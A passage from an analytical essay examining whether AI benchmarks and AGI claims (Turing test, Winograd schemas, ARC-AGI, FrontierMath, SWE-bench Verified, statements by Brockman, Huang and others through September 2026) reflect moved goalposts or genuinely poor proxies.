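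Bergen says the results force us to "rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He doubts that Turing had typos and slang in mind, and thinks Turing was imagining skill at maths and logic. But Turing did accept that a successful machine would have to fake human weaknesses. In his sample dialogue the machine pauses for half a minute and then gets an addition wrong, and he wrote that a machine playing the game would make mistakes deliberately. He may not have guessed how much of the game would consist of faking weaknesses.

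Jones and Bergen reported the result as a pass and questioned the test in the same paper, so they can't be accused of quietly raising the standard. Others have asked for more. *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody should say AI has passed until it does so under further conditions. One obvious condition is a longer conversation, but the models with a persona still passed in the fifteen-minute experiment. Another is expert judges. Requiring experts now demands more than Turing did, since his forecast was about the average interrogator, but the Loebner Prize used experts long before any machine could fool them.

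### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would be easier to mark than Turing's and harder to cheat. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". "They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. A reader has to know something about councils, protests and violence to see why.

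Levesque's rules excluded the shortcuts he could foresee. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" didn't qualify, because a program could solve it just by knowing that pills can't be pregnant. He also excluded sentences that a program could solve by checking which words often appear together, such as "racecar" and "fast". The machine was given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A simple rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it would score 50% on average.

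Kocijan and colleagues, who include several creators of the Winograd schema challenge, write that a system that solved the schemas was expected to have a reasonable amount of common sense and to be able to act intelligently in the broader sense that Turing had in mind. At first the test seemed very hard. Six systems entered the only official contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. Then a language model trained on huge amounts of text reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November. In one study, people scored 92% on about half of those sentences.

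The creators had wanted a challenge that was easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate test of common sense, and they concluded that it met the first two aims but not the third. Both claims about what a pass would show "turned out to be false". By their own analysis, they had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to resolve a pronoun, a machine would have to do so as well.

Several people had made the same objection in advance, which suggests it wasn't just an excuse invented after the fact. Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, emailed one of the challenge's creators in February 2011 to predict that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve it without any understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, said that year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, later built the first system to do much better than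 chance.

In experiments, Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove accidental clues, and the models' performance fell significantly. They thought some of the models' success came from leaks in the training data, so the challenge was partly compromised as well as a poor proxy for common sense. But Kocijan and colleagues point out that this study covered only systems trained on labelled examples of the task, not the later ones that learned from raw text alone. Their other evidence is that the language models of 2022 often talked nonsense. This supports their verdict on the test, but it can't show that today's models lack common sense.

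Others tried to repair the test with WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences, filtered to remove problems that an existing model solved too easily. A system soon scored 91.2% on it, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common sense and found that many of the filtered sentences broke Levesque's rules.

The test's creators now doubt that any collection of short, similar questions can test common sense. They suggest that a better test might use free-form answers, even though these are harder to mark. They are probably right about the short questions, but a multiple-choice score leaves no room for argument about whether a machine has passed. People judging an open-ended conversation about a pot falling off a counter can become stricter without noticing.

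### The ARC-AGI series

In 2019 François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. With it he released a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later set up with Mike Knoop, has replaced the puzzles twice while keeping the same definition of intelligence.

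The first set of puzzles lasted five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of simple operations. By the end of the 2024 contest the best score was 55.5%, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) took the benchmark's survival as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". That was a poor inference, because the contestants worked with limited computing power. Within weeks, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet wrote in his report of the result that o3 was not AGI and that he expected it to do badly on a harder set already in preparation.

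ARC Prize released that set, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025. It has the same format as the first set, but its rules involve several steps or the meaning of symbols. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, up from 30 in the first set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% and that the best commercial result was 54%. By March 2026 both sets were "effectively saturated", according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

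ARC Prize suspects that the puzzles had also leaked indirectly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct ones. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code while solving a puzzle, correctly reading 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt never mentioned the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that. The foundation also credits the first two versions with detecting a real advance, the arrival of models that reason before they answer.

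ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces still puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score for each level depends on how many actions the machine needs compared with a typical successful human player:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)², with the ratio capped at 1.15

A machine that needs 100 actions on a level where a person needs 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a game of five levels. A machine that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a person, earns 25% on each. Those levels carry 6 of the 15 units of weight, so it scores 10% for the game. A machine that finished only the easy first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%, while the best model at launch scored 0.5%.

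ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games, so a machine can score well below 100% and still match an ordinary person.

#### One model, two scores

At launch, ARC Prize refused to use a harness for official scores. It had found that a harness built for particular games raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A score like that would mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

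OpenAI objected in July that the official set-up still imposed choices about what a model could remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model could see brief notes on its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI turned on two general features of its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

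When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which lets every company's model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% on games that ARC Prize does not publish. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

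Most of the gap therefore seems to come from memory rather than from skill at working out the games. Human testers remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because it treats all their models alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

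Whether Astra has passed depends on the harness too. The launch paper said a machine would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency across all the private games. With the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize reported results for only one of its two private sets. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra has not done.

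#### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

A critic could use ARC Prize's own words to accuse it of moving the goalposts. The foundation says it measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". Each time machines saturate one version of its benchmark, the foundation releases a harder one and declines to call the winning system AGI.

The dates are evidence against this charge. ARC Prize's list of posts shows that a preview of ARC-AGI-3 was already public in August 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far from solved. The foundation said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it was not adding a new condition when it repeated this in September. It has also kept the same definition of AGI, which is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize changed its rule on harnesses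 openly, and the change made high scores easier to reach. It also kept the old condition alongside the new one.

Chollet has also said when he would stop. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is awkward because it depends on how inventive the test-makers are, but it can be tracked. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if Astra's score with the Adapter counts as a pass, but remains unbeaten if only the Standard harness counts. ARC Prize admits that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and that Astra's results proved this wrong. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. If ordinary people can't do those tasks easily either, a low score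 would no longer show the gap Chollet described.

### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both lost their value as benchmarks in 2026, for different reasons. FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains original research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. Unlike the office tasks in GDPval, each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

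These two scores come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026 has 43. Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, even though experts had written and reviewed them. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were so faulty that no correct solution could score, a perfect system would have scored 58%, far above the 5% that the best system scored.

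A leak is harder to rule out, because OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so answers could have reached its models. That access is not evidence that any did. Astra also later solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved. On present evidence, Tier 4 is really saturated. The test was sound, but machines became so good at what it measured that its scores no longer distinguish the best of them.

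SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs and requests from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers screened it for unfair problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said the set was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

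Leaked answers raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. The audit found about 82 problems with faulty tests, or 16% of the set, so a model that relied only on skill might struggle to get much above 84%. Beyond that, a higher score may mean that the model remembered the original solutions, or happened to write its own in the form the tests expected, rather than that it programmed better. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Critics who stopped accepting its scores still wanted to know whether a machine could fix real software, so they were not asking for a new ability.

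### Sorting the cases

| Test | What a pass was supposed to show | When machines passed | Best explanation for the doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The core of human intellect | 1997 | Poor proxy |
| Turing test | A practical answer to whether machines think | 2025, by the 50% standard | Poor proxy |
| Winograd schemas | Common sense | 2019 | Poor proxy, and partly leaked |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Ability to work out new rules | Late 2024 to March 2026 | Worn out, perhaps also a poor proxy |
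| ARC-AGI-3 | Efficient learning in unfamiliar settings | September 2026, with one of two harnesses | Unsettled |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Skill at research-level mathematics | September 2026 | Worn out by real progress |
| SWE-bench Verified | Ability to fix real software | No clear date | Flawed and leaked |

None of these cases shows test-makers quietly replacing the target after a machine had passed. But the table is a biased sample, because people who publish a test leave a dated record and expect to be held to it. A commentator who was impressed by the idea of a chess machine in 1990 but bored by the real one in 1998 probably left no record.

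The Turing test is the most doubtful entry. Turing wanted to avoid defining intelligence, so there is no agreed definition to check his test against. Critics who say the test measures only humanlikeness may have found a fault in it, or they may now want more from a thinking machine than Turing did. The results for ELIZA and the persona prompt favour the first explanation, because they show faults that anyone can see without agreeing on what thinking is.

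The assessment of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 as proxies could still change. In March 2026, models that had nearly mastered both sets scored below 1% on a closely related task, a set of new games that untrained people could finish. This seemed to be very strong evidence that the earlier tests were poor proxies, but OpenAI's experiment in July weakened it, because part of the failure came from a set-up that kept discarding the models' reasoning. It is unclear how much of the failure this explains. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games when its reasoning was kept, and nobody has published the same comparison for the models that ARC Prize tested at launch.

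## Claims since 2023 that AGI has arrived

People who announce that AGI has arrived often do so in only a sentence or two. Without a benchmark score to dispute, it is harder to check whether they have narrowed the definition.

### Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would one day recognise ChatGPT and its rivals as the first true examples of AGI. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Norvig had moved from Google to Stanford.

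They came closest to a definition when they wrote that such models were competent at nearly any "information task" a person can do, provided the task and its answer can be expressed in ordinary language and the result can be measured. This excludes manual work and things like comforting a friend, which nobody knows how to score.

As evidence, they listed five kinds of breadth. The models covered any topic people had written about online, did many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound, worked in dozens of languages, and could take on a new task when a user described it. One of their examples was a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as love and hate. By contrast, MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments for them.

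Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these flawed models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison is of limited help because an engineer could establish that ENIAC was general-purpose by checking that it could run loops and conditional instructions, but no such check exists for a language model. The two men also wrote that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions, not a yes or no, but they didn't set the pass mark needed to conclude from a scorecard that AGI is "already here".

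Some critics say that a machine must work in a particular way, for instance by manipulating symbols, before it can count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that passing the test should be enough, "and if it is not, the test should be amended". They therefore accepted that a poor test can be replaced, which is what sceptics say they are doing when they are accused of moving the goalposts.

Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placing the essay in a long line of breathless predictions. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts" in a podcast episode about the essay, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023). The episode's summary doesn't cite an earlier, stricter definition from either man.

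Some of the disagreement was about labels. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, published a month later, mentions the essay as an example of the view that current models are AGI. The paper rates ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". Someone who accepted that rating could still say either that AGI had arrived or that it hadn't, depending on which level they thought should count as AGI.

Agüera y Arcas has not changed his mind. In September 2026 he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a machine much broader ability, because predicting the next word requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He also complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence.

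Two veterans of the field gave Musser replies that partly support him. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason much better, which is a standard well above human level. Ben Goertzel said that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. But being able to do what Goertzel does hardly puts a machine below human level. His objection about creativity is more serious, though creativity isn't among the five abilities that he and Pennachin listed in 2007. His robot student test of 2012 would give him a stronger objection.

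### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes enough of it to set out the argument in steps:

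1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Humans have it. Some people deny that anyone does, but Chen and his colleagues set that view aside.
3. It has no exact threshold, only clear cases. A person has it and a pocket calculator doesn't.
4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines in the same way.
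5. The best models converse like people and match experts in some fields, which is more evidence than we ask of any individual person.
6. By reasonable standards, therefore, these models are generally intelligent.

Chen and his colleagues also answered objections in advance. To the objection that models make things up, they replied that people have false memories. To the objection that models need far more data than a child, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. They argued that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals, as an oracle that answered every question correctly would be. They also argued that it doesn't need a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio.

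The philosophers who commented under the post were mostly unconvinced, though Martin Peterson found the article "pretty good and convincing". Daniel Story noticed that the definition of AGI seems to shift. It first covers nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, Chen and his colleagues call the demand anthropocentric, even though, as Story pointed out, they had defined AGI by reference to humans. If catching a ball is a cognitive task, they narrowed their definition within a few pages. They would say it isn't one, since they consider motor skills separable from general intelligence. The word "cognitive" allows both readings, so Story found an ambiguity rather than a concealed change.

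Tim Maudlin attacked the fourth step, arguing that good behaviour can't guarantee intelligence. A machine that looked up its replies in a table listing a good reply to every possible typed conversation would behave perfectly and understand nothing, he argued, though no one could build such a table. He added that how a thing came about affects what we can infer from its appearance. We can normally recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but not if we know that someone has been making convincing imitations.

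Chen and his colleagues could accept the table example, because they treat behaviour as evidence and not as proof. The fruit example is harder to answer. Companies train language models on human writing, so we should expect the models to sound human whether or not they are intelligent. Fluent conversation is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a stranger. This concern applies less when a model solves a problem whose answer nobody had written down.

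*Nature* also printed a letter of reply, *AI and the human mind*, in which Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text, which in his view explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. But every working machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so it's hard to see how any machine could qualify, even though Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

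### Did *Nature* print a new definition?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also object on historical grounds. In the longer version of their reply, they write that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this understanding stayed broadly stable for years. They say some people have recently weakened it by equating AGI with benchmark scores or with a share of economically useful work. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition and Goertzel's 2014 survey for the original meaning, and Chen and his colleagues as an example of the weakening.

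Their scientific argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes that the birds could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but where the evidence was thin, the models tended to sound sure, while people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge.

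These are good reasons to distrust a matching score, but weaker reasons to distrust behavioural evidence in general, because the researchers found the models' misplaced confidence by looking at their answers. A test that rewarded both people and machines for admitting doubt would have distinguished between them.

The reply also cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on what firms adopt as well as on what machines can do. It is also slightly awkward to cite in an article that objects to economic definitions of AGI, though economic results can be evidence about AGI without defining it.

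The table sets the early definitions beside the requirements that the reply treats as original, and beside the *Nature* comment.

| Requirement | Gubrud, 1997 | Pennachin and Goertzel, 2007 | Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning | Yes | Yes, above all | By implication | Slow learning is enough |
| Directing itself | Not stated | Yes | No, rewards come from outside | No |
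| How it works inside | As complex and fast as a brain | Thoughts and feelings of its own | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The critics are right to require breadth, as every early definition did, but Chen and his colleagues require it too. They wrote that "no single test is definitive", so it is unfair to suggest that they equate AGI with benchmark scores. Quattrociocchi and his coauthors have a better case on self-direction, because Pennachin and Goertzel described software that controls itself, and a model that waits for a user's request does not fully do that. The critics can also point out that Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a system that improves with experience, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories.

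The appeal to Legg and Hutter undermines the argument it is meant to support, because anyone who rejects definitions based on behaviour has to reject theirs as well. Their formula adds up the rewards an agent can expect across environments, regardless of how the agent chooses its actions. Maudlin's table, extended to cover those environments, would therefore earn the same score as a thinking being that made the same choices.

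Economic definitions of AGI aren't a recent weakening of the term either, as Gubrud and Nilsson show, and AGI researchers still hadn't agreed on its meaning in 2011. The definition in the *Nature* comment is less demanding than some early ones and about as demanding as others. Chen and his colleagues stated it openly, and no stricter definition of theirs appears in this exchange, so the evidence doesn't show that they moved the goalposts.

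Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentioned in March 2026 that "the physicist who invented the term", presumably Gubrud, had recently said that AGI was already here. Semafor doesn't give his reasons, so it's unclear whether he was applying his 1997 definition. That definition extends to physical operations, so the claim would be a bold one if he was using it.

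### September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), a journalist then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

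He was somewhat more definite elsewhere in the briefing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people to look back and say that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a news report republished in Formosa Deportiva, says he offered two kinds of evidence: "these models" were solving century-old mathematical problems, and they were useful in the economy and in people's own lives. In an interview he said that for him personally, "we're there". He repeated the claim about a new era to the investment firm a16z, according to *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), published on 15 September by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

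The head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Jensen Huang of Nvidia replied in a post on 6 September that "AGI has arrived".

Huang gave no definition of AGI, and accounts differ on whether Brockman did. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans", but that wording comes from OpenAI's looser summary of its mission. AGI Society, which runs the research conferences on AGI, found no particular definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. The Society is probably right, since none of Brockman's published remarks from the launch contains a definition.

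#### Earlier statements by the same two men

Both had talked about AGI a few months before. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. His working definition, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* calls modest, was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Days earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had published a framework for testing a machine on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing it with people on each (Fortune, 2026). Creating one successful app would be little evidence of ability in most of those faculties.

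If Huang was still using his March definition in September, then by that definition AGI had arrived six months earlier, before Astra. If he was using a more demanding one, he had raised the standard without saying so, which is what people usually accuse sceptics of doing. Neither supports the charge that he narrowed the definition.

It is harder to tell whether Brockman changed his standard. Soon after Huang's interview, he said that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He described it as uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. By September he thought it had arrived. Astra may have closed the gap, but OpenAI's own figures leave room for doubt. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A person might fail some of those tasks too, so the scores don't settle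 the question. Brockman could settle it by saying whether he was still using his spring description.

#### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The evidence fell into three groups.

Besides its scores on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and the two tests above, Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The Society took most of these figures from OpenAI.

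For two older proposals, the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it relied on "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Carrying results over from one model to the next is risky, at least for the Turing test, because GPT-4.5's result depended on its persona prompt.

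Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. The Society started from a survey of tests that includes the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. The coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a score on a computer benchmark cannot show that it can.

The Society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Other mathematicians had not yet examined the result. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

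ARC Prize did not join others in concluding from Astra's score on its benchmark that AGI had arrived. It said that Astra represented meaningful progress, but "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age. It had already warned that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI. Semafor had described the benchmark in March as one that would warn when AGI arrived. The two positions are compatible, because a benchmark can give a useful warning without providing proof. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

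### Who gains from saying yes or no

Huang has an obvious financial interest in claiming that AGI has arrived. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, and Huang's post promised that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would soon be running. TechSpot wrote that he sounded as though he was just trying to sell more of them. His claim doesn't seem to have lifted Nvidia's share price, since *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) set out to explain why the market didn't care. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argues more generally that promises of AGI are central to the laboratories' pitch to investors.

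But Sam Altman, Jakub Pachocki and Brockman all presumably want OpenAI to prosper, and only Brockman announced an era, so that shared interest can't explain why he did and the others didn't. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and never mentioned AGI. Days before the launch, Altman called AGI "at best" a very poorly defined term and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. On the day of Huang's post, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

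Sceptics have interests as well. Marcus has built a public reputation on doubting this technology, and he would lose some of it if he conceded. ARC Prize needs benchmarks that machines haven't beaten yet. Professors benefit from attention whichever side they take. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four reasons for people's reluctance to recognise AGI: healthy doubt about the tests, attachment to rival theories, belief in human uniqueness and worry about the economy. Some sceptics may well have the last three motives, but pointing that out doesn't answer their arguments.

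Statements that go against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. ARC Prize published a score of 99.9% on its own benchmark, which left the benchmark almost no room to measure further progress. Huang, who sells the hardware for AI agents, conceded that the agents couldn't build a company like his.

### A vague term close to its threshold

Raising the bar and narrowing the definition both change a standard, but disputes can also grow when nobody changes one. People driving north from London start to argue around Nottingham about what "the north of England" covers, though none of them has changed what they mean by it and people flying in from Sydney to visit the region rarely argue about it.

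AGI was a distant target for decades, and a vague term was good enough. Suppose four people define it differently. The first means competence at almost any task that someone can pose in words, the second most desk work with help on call, the third most paid work without help, and the fourth all paid work, including manual jobs. While machines can do none of these, all four people agree that AGI doesn't exist and have no reason to compare definitions. Once machines meet the first definition, the first person disagrees with the other three. When machines meet the second, the group splits evenly, and four of the six possible pairs disagree. The number of disagreeing pairs falls to three when machines meet the third definition and to zero when they meet the fourth. Disagreement is therefore greatest when machines meet some of the definitions but not others, even though nobody has changed their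 definition.

Actual claims that AGI has arrived are spread out in much the same way. TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026) describes one by the investor Marc Andreessen.

| Speaker | Date of claim | What had reached AGI | Standard given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | October 2023 | ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude | Competence at nearly any task that people can pose in words and score |
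| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | Current language models | Almost all human cognitive tasks |
| Huang | March 2026 | Existing AI | Creating a briefly viral app worth $1 billion |
| Andreessen | 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 | As smart as a person |
| Brockman | September 2026 | Astra, perhaps | None |
| Huang | September 2026 | Astra | None |

Some observers take the wide disagreement over whether Astra is AGI as evidence that it is not. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) argues that if a machine had really crossed the threshold, the argument would be over. That would follow if everyone had the same threshold in mind, but the same article lists four incompatible definitions, from OpenAI, Chollet, DeepMind and Anthropic. With several thresholds in use, the disagreement shows only that Astra has passed some and not others.

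The vagueness of "AGI" explains Agüera y Arcas's position well, because he has said the same thing since 2023 while the argument grew. It doesn't clear everyone of moving the goalposts, because a speaker can reinterpret a vague term to suit the latest result, and nobody can catch the change without a definite standard to compare it with. Huang's two announcements are open to that suspicion.

It's also hard to tell whether people are changing their criteria for AGI or spelling out, for the first time, criteria they had held all along. *A Definition of AGI* says that the criteria "continually shift" as machines master tasks that once seemed to need human intellect, but either process could give that impression. The two explanations predict different things. If the criteria were only vague, the argument should die down once machines meet the strictest definition now in print. If sceptics are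 raising the bar, they will respond to that success with a stricter definition of AGI.

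## Experiments on how people react to machine achievements

### The AI effect as researchers described it

AI researchers complained about the AI effect long before anyone tested it. Their complaints are known today mostly as one-line sayings, and small differences in wording change the accusation.

The best-known saying about goalpost-moving is Tesler's theorem, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later wrote in his CV that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Only Tesler's wording implies that people raise the bar for intelligence, because Hofstadter's is about the name of a research field. People can start calling speech recognition "software" instead of "AI" without deciding that understanding speech takes no intelligence.

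The historian Pamela McCorduck made both complaints in *Machines Who Think*. In one passage, she writes that critics respond to each new success by denying that it is thinking. In another, she describes an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. People usually cite the 2004 edition, but the book first came out in 1979, so a remark cited to 2004 may date from 1979.

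The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in March 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it "just a computation". In his account, the ability loses its status because people learn how it works, which isn't quite the same as losing it because a machine has it. People credit John McCarthy with another remark about the label, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", but they quote it at second hand and without a date.

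*AI Evaluation* (2014) explains the effect without accusing anyone. Most AI research follows Minsky's definition of AI as building machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A machine may do such a task without being intelligent, and the paper says people often stop treating a task as an AI problem once machines solve it "without full-fledged intelligence". On this account, people would be responding to the discovery that the task was a poor proxy for intelligence.

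None of this testimony can show how common the AI effect is. Suppose 1,000 people hear that a program has beaten a champion at a game, and 900 are impressed or indifferent and say nothing. Of the 100 who object, 80 always considered the game a poor test and 20 have just changed their minds. The programmer hears 100 objections and could sincerely report that people always move the goalposts, although only 2% did. Most of the witnesses were also AI researchers, who had reason to remember critics who belittled their work.

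### Santoro and Monin's five studies

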